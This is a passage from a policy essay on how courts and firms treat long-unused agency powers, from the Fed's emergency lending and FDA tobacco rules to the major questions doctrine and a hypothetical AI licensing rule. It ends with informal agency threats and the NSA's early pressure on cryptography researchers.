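The Fed could still act quickly under the narrowed power. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted markets, it opened six programmes under section 13(3). It revived three from 2008, closely copied a fourth, and created two to buy corporate debt. The Treasury pledged $50 billion to cover possible losses. This time Congress responded by adding money. On March 25 the Senate passed a relief bill with at least $454 billion to support the Fed's lending, provided that the lending still met section 13(3)'s requirements. The Fed later added support for smaller businesses and municipalities, and wound the programmes down as conditions improved.

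Because Congress had written limits on the Fed's power in 2010, it could support the second use without reopening the argument about bailouts. Unusually, Congress set most of those limits only after it had seen how the Fed used the power. Waiting was acceptable because the loans had made a profit. It might not be with a power over AI, because a bad first use could cause harm that nobody can make up for.

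### Waiting for evidence while an industry grows

An agency facing a new technology often has reason to wait because it doesn't yet know enough. In *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (2016), the legal scholar Wansley argued that this leads to predictable failure. The agency needs facts to answer public comments, estimate a rule's costs and benefits, and defend the rule in court, but those facts don't exist early in a technology's life. Companies can make this harder by flooding the agency with comments, knowing that a judge may ask whether it answered them.

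While the agency gathers facts, the industry becomes harder to regulate. A young industry may consist of start-ups with no lobbyists or trade association, but a few years later it has both, as well as employees with a stake in it. Wansley calls this interest group entrenchment. He distinguishes it from social norm entrenchment, in which the public comes to depend on a technology and would resist limits even if no company lobbied. He imagines a discovery that mobile phones cause cancer. The government could probably have restricted phones in the early 1990s, when few Americans had one, but would find it far harder today. He is less sure that agencies should act early to prevent social norm entrenchment, because majority opposition to a rule may be a good reason not to have it.

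Wansley proposes letting an agency impose a temporary moratorium on a risky new technology while it organises experiments, randomised where possible, to learn how dangerous the technology is and which safeguards work. The agency could start without ordinary rulemaking, and courts could not review some of its decisions. When the experiments ended, it would have to begin writing a rule or lift the moratorium. He thought that the full scheme needed a new statute and that Congress was very unlikely to pass one.

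Wansley concedes that he cannot prove his claims in the abstract. He relies on case studies of fracking and e-cigarettes, and describes his evidence on autonomous vehicles as only suggestive. His account fits the FDA's experience well, since by 2024 the agency felt obliged to spare most tests already on sale. His account doesn't explain the CFPB's delay. The bureau needed only "reasonable cause" to use its power. It believed consumer complaints could meet that standard, and it had a database of them going back to 2011. Its leaders seem to have had the evidence they needed but not wanted to use the power.

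His plan is also hard to apply to the most serious risks from AI. He excludes many catastrophic risks because randomised experiments on them may be impossible or unethical. He also excludes harms that take decades to appear, because a moratorium that long would not be temporary. A moratorium without an experiment would still provide time, but it would lack the results that are supposed to end it. The Fed's programmes are a mildly encouraging precedent for time limits. The Fed repeatedly extended them in 2008 and 2009, but stopped new lending under all of them in 2010. However, its borrowers had a reason to leave because they were paying interest, whereas companies that benefit from a ban on a rival's product would want the ban to continue.

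### The powers that nobody hears about

The CFPB and the Fed are easy to study because both eventually used their powers. A power that an agency never uses produces no orders or lawsuits, and few people write about it. Even the CFPB's phrase "dormant authority" comes from its announcement that it was starting to use such a power. Lists of past cases therefore include too many powers that agencies eventually used, including the familiar examples of tobacco and greenhouse gases, and make dormant powers seem more likely to be used than they are.

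The same bias exists within each case. The CFPB designated fewer than 20 companies, and the public knows the names of only two, both of which fought back. Anyone judging the power by those two companies' orders would miss the majority, which consented. Similarly, the Fed's activations of 1966 and 1969 led to no loans, and Wheelock mentions them only in an endnote.

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, noted that earlier writers had mostly picked precedents for AI regulation by intuition, and tried to choose them more systematically. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched all the US federal agencies for which they could find data for "extreme" cases, those that scored highest on traits an AI regulator might need. They measured the share of each agency's staff with doctorates and counted the restrictive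 words in its regulations, its large fines against companies in the S&P 500 stock index, and terms about assessing risk and uncertainty. They dropped a sixth measure, on rare disasters, because they couldn't get valid results.

The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the combined score of the second-place Federal Reserve. The researchers warned that the results were suggestions for further study, not endorsements or firm rankings. Some of the scores are clearly crude, such as the FDA's zero for attention to uncertainty.

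This method suits their purpose of finding models for an active AI regulator, but it would miss most dormant powers. Three of the five measures count words in published regulations, and another counts fines, so a power with no rule and no enforcement adds nothing to an agency's score. Section 13(3) had no rule of its own until 2015, seven years after the Fed used it to lend hundreds of billions of dollars. Anderson-Samways and colleagues do not include the CFPB in their list of 16 high-scoring agencies.

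A fairer sample would start with the statutes. A researcher could list every emergency or discretionary power that Congress granted in some period, then find out which ones agencies used, ignored or lost. The results might well make dormant powers look less useful, since agencies tend to revive the ones that fit the problem at hand. They might also make such powers look legally safer, because courts seldom review a power that companies accept.

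## How courts treat a power used late or for the first time

When a company sues over a long-unused power, a judge has to decide whether the years of non-use count against the agency. The Supreme Court gave two answers in the mid-20th century, both in cases about the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Companies tend to cite one and agencies the other.

### Candy and salt

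Bunte Brothers made candy in Illinois and sold some of it in "break and take" packages, in which chance determined how much the buyer got. The FTC considered this an unfair method of competition and had barred some 120 of Bunte's competitors from selling such candy across state lines. Bunte sold its packages only within Illinois, where those competitors could not offer the same kind of package. The FTC ordered Bunte to stop. The statute covered unfair methods of competition "in commerce", meaning interstate commerce, and the FTC argued that the phrase included local sales that hurt interstate sellers.

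Bunte won in *Federal Trade Commission v. Bunte Brothers, Inc.* (1941). Justice Frankfurter wrote for the Supreme Court that a power Congress has granted cannot "evaporate through lack of administrative exercise". But he took the FTC's failure to claim this power in its first 25 years as evidence that Congress had never granted it. The FTC had also asked Congress in 1935 for authority over transactions "affecting" commerce and had not received it. Frankfurter concluded that federal control over so many local businesses should wait for "a clearer mandate from Congress".

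Justice Douglas and two colleagues dissented. Douglas pointed out that the FTC had argued for a version of this power as early as 1921, and that agencies put off using powers for various practical reasons. He thought the 1935 request proved only that people had doubts about the statute. Congress gave the FTC the wider jurisdiction in 1975, 34 years after the ruling.

The case agencies most like to cite is *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950). The FTC had obtained a court decree against the pricing practices of a group of salt producers, who filed reports showing that they had complied. About four years later, it demanded new and far more detailed reports. Two companies refused, arguing among other things that the FTC had never used its reporting power in this way. Justice Jackson answered that long disuse may justify "close scrutiny" of whether a power exists, but that powers once granted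 "are not lost by being allowed to lie dormant", since an agency may have lacked money or had more urgent work. He added that an agency cannot acquire a power it never had by exercising it unchallenged. The FDA faced a similar problem in 2025, when a federal court rejected its claim of authority over laboratory-developed tests.

The two decisions conflict less than the quotations suggest. In both cases, the Court treated non-use as evidence of what Congress had granted, and it did not say in either that an agency loses a power by not using it. The statutory wording explains most of the difference. The FTC's statute plainly let it demand special reports about a company's conduct, whereas in *Bunte* the FTC needed "in commerce" to mean "affecting commerce". An agency can leave a clearly worded power unused for decades with little legal risk, but each year of non-use weakens its position if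 the wording is doubtful.

Judges can still disagree about the same words and the same history. The FTC was founded in 1914, and for most of its first five decades it proceeded case by case and sometimes said it could not write binding rules of business conduct. After it began writing them, refiners sued over a rule requiring octane ratings on petrol pumps, and a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's power in *National Petroleum Refiners Association v. FTC* (1973). In 2024 a federal judge in Texas held that the same clause of the FTC's statute gave it no power to write binding rules on unfair competition, and struck down its ban on most noncompete agreements. The FTC dropped its appeal the next year.

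### Tobacco

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 defines drugs and devices to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Nicotine affects the body, but for decades the FDA said it had no power over ordinary cigarettes. It acted only when a seller made a health claim, as one did in the 1950s when it claimed its cigarettes helped smokers lose weight. In 1977 a campaign group petitioned the FDA to regulate cigarettes. The agency refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in 1980.

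The FDA changed its position in the 1990s, after gathering evidence that manufacturers knew nicotine was addictive and controlled how much of it their products delivered. The evidence mattered because the legal definition of a drug depends on what a product's maker intends. In August 1996 the agency issued a rule that treated nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices for delivering it. The rule banned sales to anyone under 18 and restricted vending machines and advertising, but left adults free to smoke.

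Tobacco companies sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them, five to four, in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned that if the statute covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them, because the statute does not allow unsafe devices on the market and the agency had found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. Yet since 1965 Congress had passed six tobacco laws, on matters such as warning labels, that assumed cigarettes would stay on sale, all while the FDA was denying that it had jurisdiction. O'Connor also doubted that Congress would have delegated a decision of such economic and political importance "in so cryptic a fashion". Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought that the statute's definition covered nicotine, that the FDA could choose remedies short of a ban, and that an agency may change its mind when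 the evidence changes.

The FDA's past denials that it had authority over cigarettes hurt its case more than its failure to regulate them. If it had simply left cigarettes unregulated, Justice O'Connor could not have argued that Congress legislated in reliance on its denials. With laboratory tests, the FDA was careful to describe its inaction as a choice not to use authority it said it had.

In 2009 Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. The act barred the agency from banning cigarettes outright or reducing their nicotine to zero, and required it to reissue the 1996 rule with few changes, which it did in 2010. The court defeat had delayed most of those restrictions by over a decade. But the act set clear limits on the FDA's power and ended the dispute over whether Congress had meant to grant it.

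### Greenhouse gases

The Clean Air Act tells the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set standards for air pollutants from new vehicles if they endanger public health or welfare. In 1998 EPA's top lawyer said the agency had the power to do this for greenhouse gases, and in 1999 environmental groups petitioned it to do so. In 2003, under a new administration, EPA took the opposite view and denied the petition, relying partly on the tobacco case. Courts seldom review an agency's inaction, but the groups could challenge this refusal because an agency that denies a petition for a rule has to give reasons that a court can examine.

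In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), five of the nine justices held that greenhouse gases fit the Clean Air Act's broad definition of an air pollutant. Justice Stevens distinguished the case from the tobacco case because limits on vehicle emissions would not ban vehicles, and EPA had no long record of telling Congress that it lacked authority. He accepted that Congress might not have foreseen global warming, but thought it had chosen flexible language to keep the Act from becoming obsolete. In its 2009 endangerment finding, EPA concluded that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare, and it went on to set vehicle standards. An appeals court rejected challenges to the finding in 2012 and 2023, according to Mondaq's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal*.

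EPA had more trouble with factories and power plants. It read the Act to mean that once it limited a gas from cars, any large stationary source of that gas needed a permit. The Act sets the threshold at 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, which makes sense for soot but not for carbon dioxide. EPA estimated that the number of sources needing operating permits would rise from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million, so it raised the threshold for greenhouse gases, generally to 100,000 tons.

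The Supreme Court held in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that an agency cannot rewrite numbers in a statute, and that EPA's need to do so was a sign that it had misread the law. Justice Scalia wrote that the Court is sceptical when an agency finds "an unheralded power" over much of the economy in "a long-extant statute". EPA could still regulate greenhouse gases from sources that already needed permits for other pollutants. These sources produced about 83 percent of greenhouse gas emissions from stationary sources, compared with the 86 percent that EPA's full plan would have covered.

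EPA lost more heavily over the Clean Power Plan of 2015, issued under a section of the Act that it had used only a handful of times since 1970. That section lets EPA set limits that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". EPA had previously based such limits on measures a plant could take to run more cleanly, but it based the plan's limits on an expected nationwide shift in electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016, before it took effect, and six justices rejected it in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

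Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) was the first in which a majority of the Court used the name "major questions doctrine". He wrote that the doctrine requires clear permission from Congress, and that a merely plausible reading of the statute is not enough. He considered the case major because EPA had relied on a little-used provision for the power to restructure an industry, and because Congress had repeatedly declined to enact a similar programme. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that Congress writes broad provisions so that agencies can respond to "new and big problems". She also noted that the power industry had met the Clean Power Plan's emissions target without the plan, which makes it harder to see the plan as a transformation of the economy.

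The Court used similar reasoning against a national ban on evictions in 2021, a vaccine-or-test mandate for 84 million workers in 2022, and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt in 2023. In each case the government relied on broad statutory language that it had never used on that scale.

EPA now denies that it has the power it gained in 2007. On February 12, 2026, it rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed all greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. The repeal took effect on April 20 (Chemnick, 2026, *Endangerment finding takes effect, spotlight shifts to courts*). States and health and environmental groups have challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, DC. In September, EPA also repealed most of its 2024 carbon standards for power plants. By early December, no court had issued a final decision in either dispute (Johansson, 2026, *GHG Standards Repeal*).

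When EPA proposed the rescission in 2025, it argued that the vehicle section covers pollution that causes local or regional harm, and that regulating the global climate requires the clear permission described in *West Virginia*. Harvard EELP's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) finds that EPA's legal arguments may conflict with *Massachusetts*. Analysts quoted in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) thought the case was almost certain to reach the Supreme Court, where none of the five justices from the 2007 majority still sits.

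How long the eventual ruling's effect lasts depends on its grounds. If judges hold only that EPA may withdraw its finding, a later administration can make a new one. But if the Supreme Court holds that Congress never granted the power, later administrations cannot use it unless Congress passes a new law. An agency that dislikes one of its powers can therefore not only leave it unused but also keep later administrations from using it, if it can persuade a court that Congress never granted it.

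### The end of deference

The government lost several of these cases even while judges still deferred to agencies on unclear statutes. That practice, called *Chevron* deference after a 1984 case, ended in 2024 with *Loper Bright*. In that case, herring fishermen objected to paying for the federal monitors on their boats. The statute allowed monitors but did not clearly specify who paid. Chief Justice Roberts based the Court's ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, which he read as leaving questions of law to judges.

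Judges may still give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. Roberts wrote that such respect is especially warranted when the agency adopted its reading at about the time the statute passed and has kept it since. An agency invoking a dormant authority can rarely show either. After *Loper Bright*, part of the *Bunte* argument is therefore routine in statutory cases, including those too small to raise major questions.

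LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A statute told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department defined these to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers argued that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and accepted the department's definition as reasonable. Today judges would probably decide for themselves which definition fitted the statute better.

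Congress can still give an agency the final say on some matters. If a statute expressly tells an agency to define a term, judges will mostly check that the agency stayed within the bounds Congress set. Kagan's dissent in *Loper Bright* predicted that courts would nevertheless play a commanding role in deciding which rules constrain AI. The LawAI paper argues that this is somewhat overstated, because Congress can prevent it by delegating explicitly. But that doesn't much help an agency relying on a statute written before anyone had the problem at hand in mind.

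### The emergency tariffs

The most recent major ruling on a power used late concerned the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Act lets the president respond to an unusual foreign threat by, among other things, regulating imports. In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used the Act to put tariffs on goods from nearly every trading partner. At one point the combined rate on most Chinese goods was 145 percent.

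On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Roberts observed that the government's case depended on two words in the Act, "regulate" and "importation", separated by 16 others. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax. When Congress lets presidents set tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and usually adds caps, time limits or required investigations. The government also argued that a president who may block imports entirely must be able to impose a milder measure such as a tariff. Roberts replied that a tariff differs in kind from the measures the Act allows, because it raises revenue.

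The six justices in the majority agreed that non-use was important. Presidents had regularly invoked the Act for sanctions and asset freezes, so the statute itself was not dormant. But none had used it for tariffs in almost half a century, and the majority, citing *Bunte*, called this "strong evidence" that the power did not exist. The evidence was unusually good because earlier presidents had wanted tariffs, on products from car tyres to washing machines, and had used other statutes to impose them. The nearest precedent was President Nixon's import surcharge of 1971, which government lawyers defended under an older emergency law only after importers sued. A specialised appeals court accepted that defence in 1975, but the Supreme Court did not think that one limited ruling could establish what Congress meant when it passed the Act two years later.

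The majority split over the major questions doctrine. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Roberts's opinion that applied it. Kagan, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Jackson, thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. She counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the key provision, which make 99 possible actions, and found that apart from the disputed one, none involved raising revenue. The tariff case is therefore firm authority for treating non-use as evidence, but weaker authority for the major questions doctrine. Even so, the three dissenters had joined major questions decisions before and objected mainly to applying the doctrine in this case.

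### Whether novelty should count against a power

In *Debunking Antinovelty* (2017), the legal scholar Leah Litman had already criticised judges for treating the novelty of a federal law as a sign that it was unconstitutional. Congress may have passed no such law before because the problem is new, because an older law was working, or because passing laws is hard. None of these reasons is much evidence of what the Constitution permits. Litman was writing about Congress's powers, but judges have extended the same reasoning to agencies. Roberts cited the "lack of historical precedent" for the tariffs, a phrase the Court had applied in 2010 to Congress's design for an accounting oversight board.

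Daniel Deacon and Litman extended the criticism to agencies in *The New Major Questions Doctrine* (2023). They argue that the Court has turned one consideration among several into a requirement of explicit permission from Congress, and that the signs it uses to identify a major question are poor guides to what a statute means. One sign is political controversy, so opponents can weaken a rule's legal basis by creating controversy about it. Another is novelty, which puts agencies at a disadvantage when a new problem gives them reason to act.

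Gorsuch gave the fullest defence of the doctrine in his concurring opinion in the tariff case, calling it "pro-Congress". He compared the executive branch to an agent hired by Congress and argued that courts have long read an agent's powers narrowly. He cited an English case of 1786 in which judges held that a cutlers' company could not seize a member's substandard forks without express permission from Parliament. His best argument is that Congress can correct a court's mistake more easily when the court has wrongly denied a power than when it has wrongly granted one. Congress can grant a denied power by ordinary legislation, but it can rarely take back a power that a court has wrongly read into an old statute, because the president will veto the repeal and an override needs two-thirds of both houses.

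Barrett voted with Gorsuch but rejected part of his reasoning. She sees the doctrine as a way to work out what Congress most naturally meant, given that the Constitution gives legislative power to Congress. She asked why judges should make it harder for Congress to delegate a power that the Constitution allows it to delegate. Gorsuch had also accused Kagan of applying the doctrine without admitting it, since she had read equally broad words generously in earlier cases. Kagan replied that she had not adopted the doctrine.

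Gorsuch is right that repeal is hard, and his argument is especially strong for dormant authorities, because Congress has little reason to limit a power it has never seen used. But he gives too little weight to the difficulty of passing any law. Congress took nine years to respond to the tobacco ruling and 34 to respond to *Bunte*, and it has never enacted anything like the Clean Power Plan. The doctrine protects Congress's right to decide, but in practice often neither Congress nor the agency decides, which is a serious drawback when a danger grows quickly.

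Non-use is also much stronger evidence when officials faced the problem and had a motive to use the power, as presidents did with tariffs, than when the problem is new. The federal workplace safety agency had never required vaccination on such a scale in its first fifty years, but it had not faced a pandemic like COVID-19 either. The Court still counted the lack of precedent against the agency.

### An AI licensing rule under an old statute

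In a hypothetical case, a 1978 law lets the Commerce Department "set conditions on the sale of data-processing systems as needed to protect the public". The department used this power twice in the 1980s, over fire hazards in office computers, and then stopped using it. In 2023 a department official told a Senate committee that the department would need a new law to license AI. In 2027 it issues a rule under the 1978 law requiring developers to get a licence before releasing any frontier model. A court would have to answer roughly these questions.

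1. Can anyone sue yet? The rule is final and carries penalties, so a developer with a model ready for release could sue immediately. If the department had only published a warning, the developer would probably have to wait.
2. Did Congress expressly leave this decision to the department? A clause telling it to define "data-processing system" would help a good deal after *Loper Bright*. The imaginary law has no such clause.
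3. What do the words most naturally mean? A model is arguably a data-processing system. But most customers use frontier models over the internet without buying a copy, and a judge might doubt that there is any "sale", much as the judge in the 2025 laboratory-test case doubted that a service could be a device. A licence before release is also a lot to find in the word "conditions".
4. What have the department and Congress done since 1978? The decades of non-use should count for little, because there were no frontier models to license. The official's statement of 2023 would hurt more, like the FDA's disclaimers on tobacco. Opponents would also point to AI bills that Congress considered and did not pass.
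5. Is this a major question? It almost certainly is, given the money and political attention involved, and the 1978 wording is not clear permission.
6. If the power exists, did the department use it properly? It would have to answer public comments, justify the rule and explain why it had changed its mind since 2023.

Some judges would change the order of these questions or omit one. In the tariff case, Roberts turned to the major questions doctrine before examining the statute's wording in detail, and Kagan would have left out the fifth question.

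The rule would probably fail. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, likewise concluded that a system of government approval for AI models would need new legislation because of the major questions doctrine. Brookings' *The Supreme Court's major questions doctrine and AI regulation* (2023), however, argued that the Court's standards are too vague for anyone to know in advance which actions will survive. It also suggested, with some irony, that the doctrine might be a partisan tool for striking down Democratic policies. That suggestion is harder to defend now that Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett have applied the doctrine to a Republican president's central economic policy.

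A new law would not remove the risk entirely. The LawAI paper describes a hypothetical licensing statute that lets the Commerce Department define and update the technical conditions for coverage. The department at first uses a threshold based on the amount of computation used to train a model. Ten years later, someone invents a kind of AI that needs much less computation to become highly capable, and the department switches to a test of what models can do. A sceptical court could decide that Congress had not clearly authorised the broader test, even though Congress had written the statute for frontier models.

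The Commerce Department in the 1978 example would be more likely to win in court if it imposed a narrower requirement. Requiring developers to report serious security failures would cost them far less than a licensing system, and the case would resemble *Morton Salt* more than *West Virginia*. A connection to national security might also help. In the tariff case, Roberts rejected a general exception for foreign affairs, but he relied on the Constitution's grant of the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone. He accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents wide latitude in other foreign and security matters. A rule on sending model weights abroad would therefore be more likely to survive than one on releasing a chatbot domestically, provided that the statute mentions exports.

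## How a power influences firms before it is used

Companies often comply with a regulator long before a court can rule on whether the regulator has the power it claims. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech calling on internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including customers' freedom to use the applications they chose. No FCC rule required this. The next year the agency investigated Madison River Communications, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet phone calls. Within a month the company signed a settlement promising to follow Powell's principles and paid $15,000. It never admitted wrongdoing or accepted that the FCC had authority over the matter.

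The FCC later tried to enforce similar principles against Comcast, a far larger company, and Comcast sued. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the law the FCC relied on did not give it jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service. The FCC might well have lost to Madison River too, but Madison River never challenged its jurisdiction.

### Wu's defence of threats

The legal scholar Tim Wu regards Powell's speech as an example of good regulation. In *Agency Threats* (2011), Wu considers when an agency should prefer an informal threat to a binding rule, and argues that threats suit fast-changing industries, where the facts are unclear and shifting. He counts warning letters, speeches and private meetings as threats, but not studies or general guidelines.

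Wu compares threats with the agency's alternatives. The agency could write a rule, but the rule would rest on poor information, would probably last a long time, and might spend years in court. It could also do nothing, but then the industry's habits and business models may settle before anyone has spoken for the public. A threat lets officials state a concern quickly and drop it if they turn out to be wrong. A company that disagrees can carry on and see whether the agency acts. He adds that companies may also prefer threats to the paralysis of formal procedure.

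He also cites letters in which the FTC warned sellers of "bamboo" clothing that the fabric might be rayon. He thinks such letters are especially useful when an agency lacks the facts it would need to sue, because a letter can "simply put a stop to the activity in question".

Wu argues that threats are much harder to justify in a mature industry, where an agency can find out what it needs to know and write a rule. He considers some uses presumptively abusive, such as a threat meant to get around an explicit limit Congress has placed on the agency. He also concedes that officials do abuse threats, and that his case for them depends on "faith that agencies will be good proxies for the public's interest".

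### Brito's reply

Jerry Brito, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, called Wu's argument wrong and dangerous. In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, he first disputes that an agency must choose between making law and doing nothing. An agency that lacks facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start writing a rule and abandon it. The FCC opened an inquiry into internet providers in 2007, three years after Powell's speech, but could have opened one before the speech. In a real emergency, the Administrative Procedure Act lets agencies issue rules quickly.

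Brito also thinks that officials who know too little to write a good rule know too little to make a good threat. Wu argues that mistakes do less harm when nothing is binding. But agencies would have no reason to make threats that companies could safely ignore, and if companies can't ignore them, mistaken threats do real damage. Wu can partly answer this, because a threat may sway companies that were already unsure while leaving a determined one free to resist. Neither writer has much data on how many companies are in a position to resist.

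Judges rarely get to correct the mistakes. Brito's example is the FDA's warning letters, which are hard to challenge in court but can be costly to ignore. The agency has sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a recipient until it resolves the matter, which can mean a drug company loses its largest customer.

Brito's deepest objection concerns the rule of law, which he follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in defining as people's ability to foresee how the government will use its coercive powers and plan accordingly. Wu's list of abusive threats doesn't help much with this, because officials would be policing themselves. Brito adds that Powell's speech breaks Wu's own rule, since the FCC was acting outside the authority Congress had given it. This is a little unfair, because no court had yet ruled on the question in 2004. However, it shows a gap in the list, where Wu warns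 agencies not to cross explicit limits but says less about powers they may not have.

The bamboo case also supports Wu less than he thought. He wrote that the FTC's letters led to formal action against manufacturers, but Brito found that the FTC had charged four manufacturers in August 2009, before it wrote to 78 retailers in January 2010. The letters therefore extended an ordinary enforcement campaign rather than replacing one.

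Brito's main example is Buckyballs, a desk toy made of small, powerful magnets that two friends began selling in 2009 with $2,000. The toy sold well, but children swallowed the magnets and suffered intestinal blockages. In March 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission told the company that its "13+" label did not meet a new standard, which set the age at 14. The company changed the label to say the toy should be kept away from all children, and worked with the commission on a voluntary recall. By Brito's account, the commission's threats still drove the company out of business later. He admits this is one anecdote. It is also a difficult example for his argument, because the danger to children was real and the magnets would have stayed on sale if the commission had waited for a court.

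Wu had ended his essay by joking that Don Corleone, the mafia boss in *The Godfather*, also pursued his regulatory goals through threats. Brito took the comparison seriously and likened Powell's speech to the start of a protection racket. The mafia comparison has since become common in commentary on President Trump, according to an essay in Lawfare. The essay mentions warnings that broadcasters will face regulatory retaliation unless they curb speech that officials dislike. Wu's faith in agencies is harder to share when they make threats for purposes like that.

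### The company's calculation

Whether a company can afford to ignore a threat depends partly on arithmetic. Let C be the cost of doing what the agency wants. Let q be the chance that the agency invokes its power against a company that refuses, and s the chance that the courts then uphold it. L is the lasting loss if they do. D is the loss that the company suffers before any court rules, such as legal fees, a delayed product, nervous customers and a lower share price. The company complies if

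C < q(sL + D).

D is not multiplied by the chance of losing in court because the company bears it whether it wins or loses. A company that wins its case is freed from the restriction but rarely gets its money back.

Suppose that complying would cost a company $5 million, and that there is a 10% chance the agency invokes its power and a 30% chance the power then survives in court. If the agency invokes it, the company loses $100 million before a ruling, and another $500 million if the power survives. The expected loss from refusing to comply is 0.1 × (0.3 × 500 + 100), or $25 million, so the company complies. Even if its lawyers are certain that the agency would lose, the expected loss is 0.1 × 100, or $10 million, which is twice the cost of complying, so a power that would never survive a lawsuit can still change what companies do.

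| Situation (amounts in $ millions) | q | s | L | D | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful power | 0.1 | 0.3 | 500 | 100 | 25 |
| Power certain to fail in court | 0.1 | 0 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Power certain to fail, with a quick ruling | 0.1 | 0 | 500 | 20 | 2 |
| Drastic power, almost never used | 0.005 | 0.9 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 27.5 |

If compliance costs $5 million, the company would refuse only when a quick ruling would cut its early losses. So courts that can suspend an order within days protect it more than courts that reliably strike down weak claims. The drastic power resembles what *When Agencies Go Nuclear* (Daniels 2012) calls a "regulatory nuke", a power that can destroy a company or shake the economy but is politically unusable in all but the most extreme cases. In the example, a one-in-200 chance of its use is enough for a company to take it seriously.

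D can also include losses unrelated to the dispute. An agency that grants licences or approves mergers can use that position to win concessions it might not get otherwise. *Regulatory Leveraging* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2016) compares this practice to a dominant company's use of one product to distort competition for another. A company that expects to need the same officials' approval next year may comply with a demand it would otherwise fight.

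The calculation also helps explain why weak powers stay untested. The company that sues bears all of D, while its competitors share the benefit if it wins, so each company would rather another sued first. Trade associations can spread the expense, as the clinical laboratories' association did when it challenged the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests. But an association usually needs a formal rule to challenge, and no court reviews a threat if every company quietly complies with it.

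In practice, companies don't know q, and officials can raise companies' estimates of it just by giving a speech. Some companies will overestimate q and concede more than the agency wanted, or delay investment until the law is clearer. Others will find that complying protects them less than they hoped, because the agency asks for more. The formula also doesn't show whether the public benefits, which depends on whether the threatened practice is dangerous. A threat may be a very efficient way to prevent a dangerous practice, but it can also have a chilling effect by discouraging companies from doing something harmless.

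### When threats go on too long

When companies obey an agency's threat, the agency also loses its reason to write a rule. In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014), the legal scholar Nathan Cortez argues that a tentative first response to a new technology can become a weak default that officials find difficult to abandon. Officials often change course only after a shock, usually a tragedy or another large failure.

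Cortez's main example is the FDA's policy on medical software. As computers spread through medicine in the 1980s, the agency issued informal statements, including a 1989 draft policy that it never finalized and withdrew only in 2005. He finds that this fits Wu's model "strikingly well", because the agency faced a new technology, knew little about where it was heading and avoided premature rules. But computing changed so much that the statements became outdated, and developers were left with a policy written for much older computers.

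In 2016 Congress settled part of the question itself by removing a large group of programs that help doctors make decisions from the legal definition of a medical device. Cortez notes in *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* that the FDA had largely treated software like physical devices since the 1980s. The agency then began to experiment with checking products after release instead of before, and with assessing software companies as well as each product.

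Cortez contrasts this with the FCC, which also began with threats but turned its internet principles into binding rules in 2010. He recommends threats only as a short step towards binding action. An agency that worries about acting too early can vary a rule's timing or enforcement, for instance by making the rule expire unless officials renew it.

The FCC is an awkward model because a federal appeals court struck down the core of its 2010 rules in 2014. But after the ruling, companies and the public knew the limits of the agency's power, which had remained unclear through ten years of speeches and settlements. The FDA's approach to software left the limits of its power unclear for longer but avoided such a defeat, which gives any agency that doubts its own authority a strong incentive to copy it.

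### The cryptographers and the arms-export rules

Cryptographers have worked under a doubtful government power for longer than most companies have. Until the 1970s, the US government had a near monopoly on advanced cryptography through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a paper on the principles behind modern encryption. The NSA regarded the technique as classified, although it accepted that they had not used secret material.

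In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a related conference. He warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the law. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and its regulations treated some cryptography as a munition that needed an export licence, and a paper with foreign readers was arguably an export. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own, according to Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*. If the committee was right, the NSA benefited from Meyer's threat without having decided to make it.

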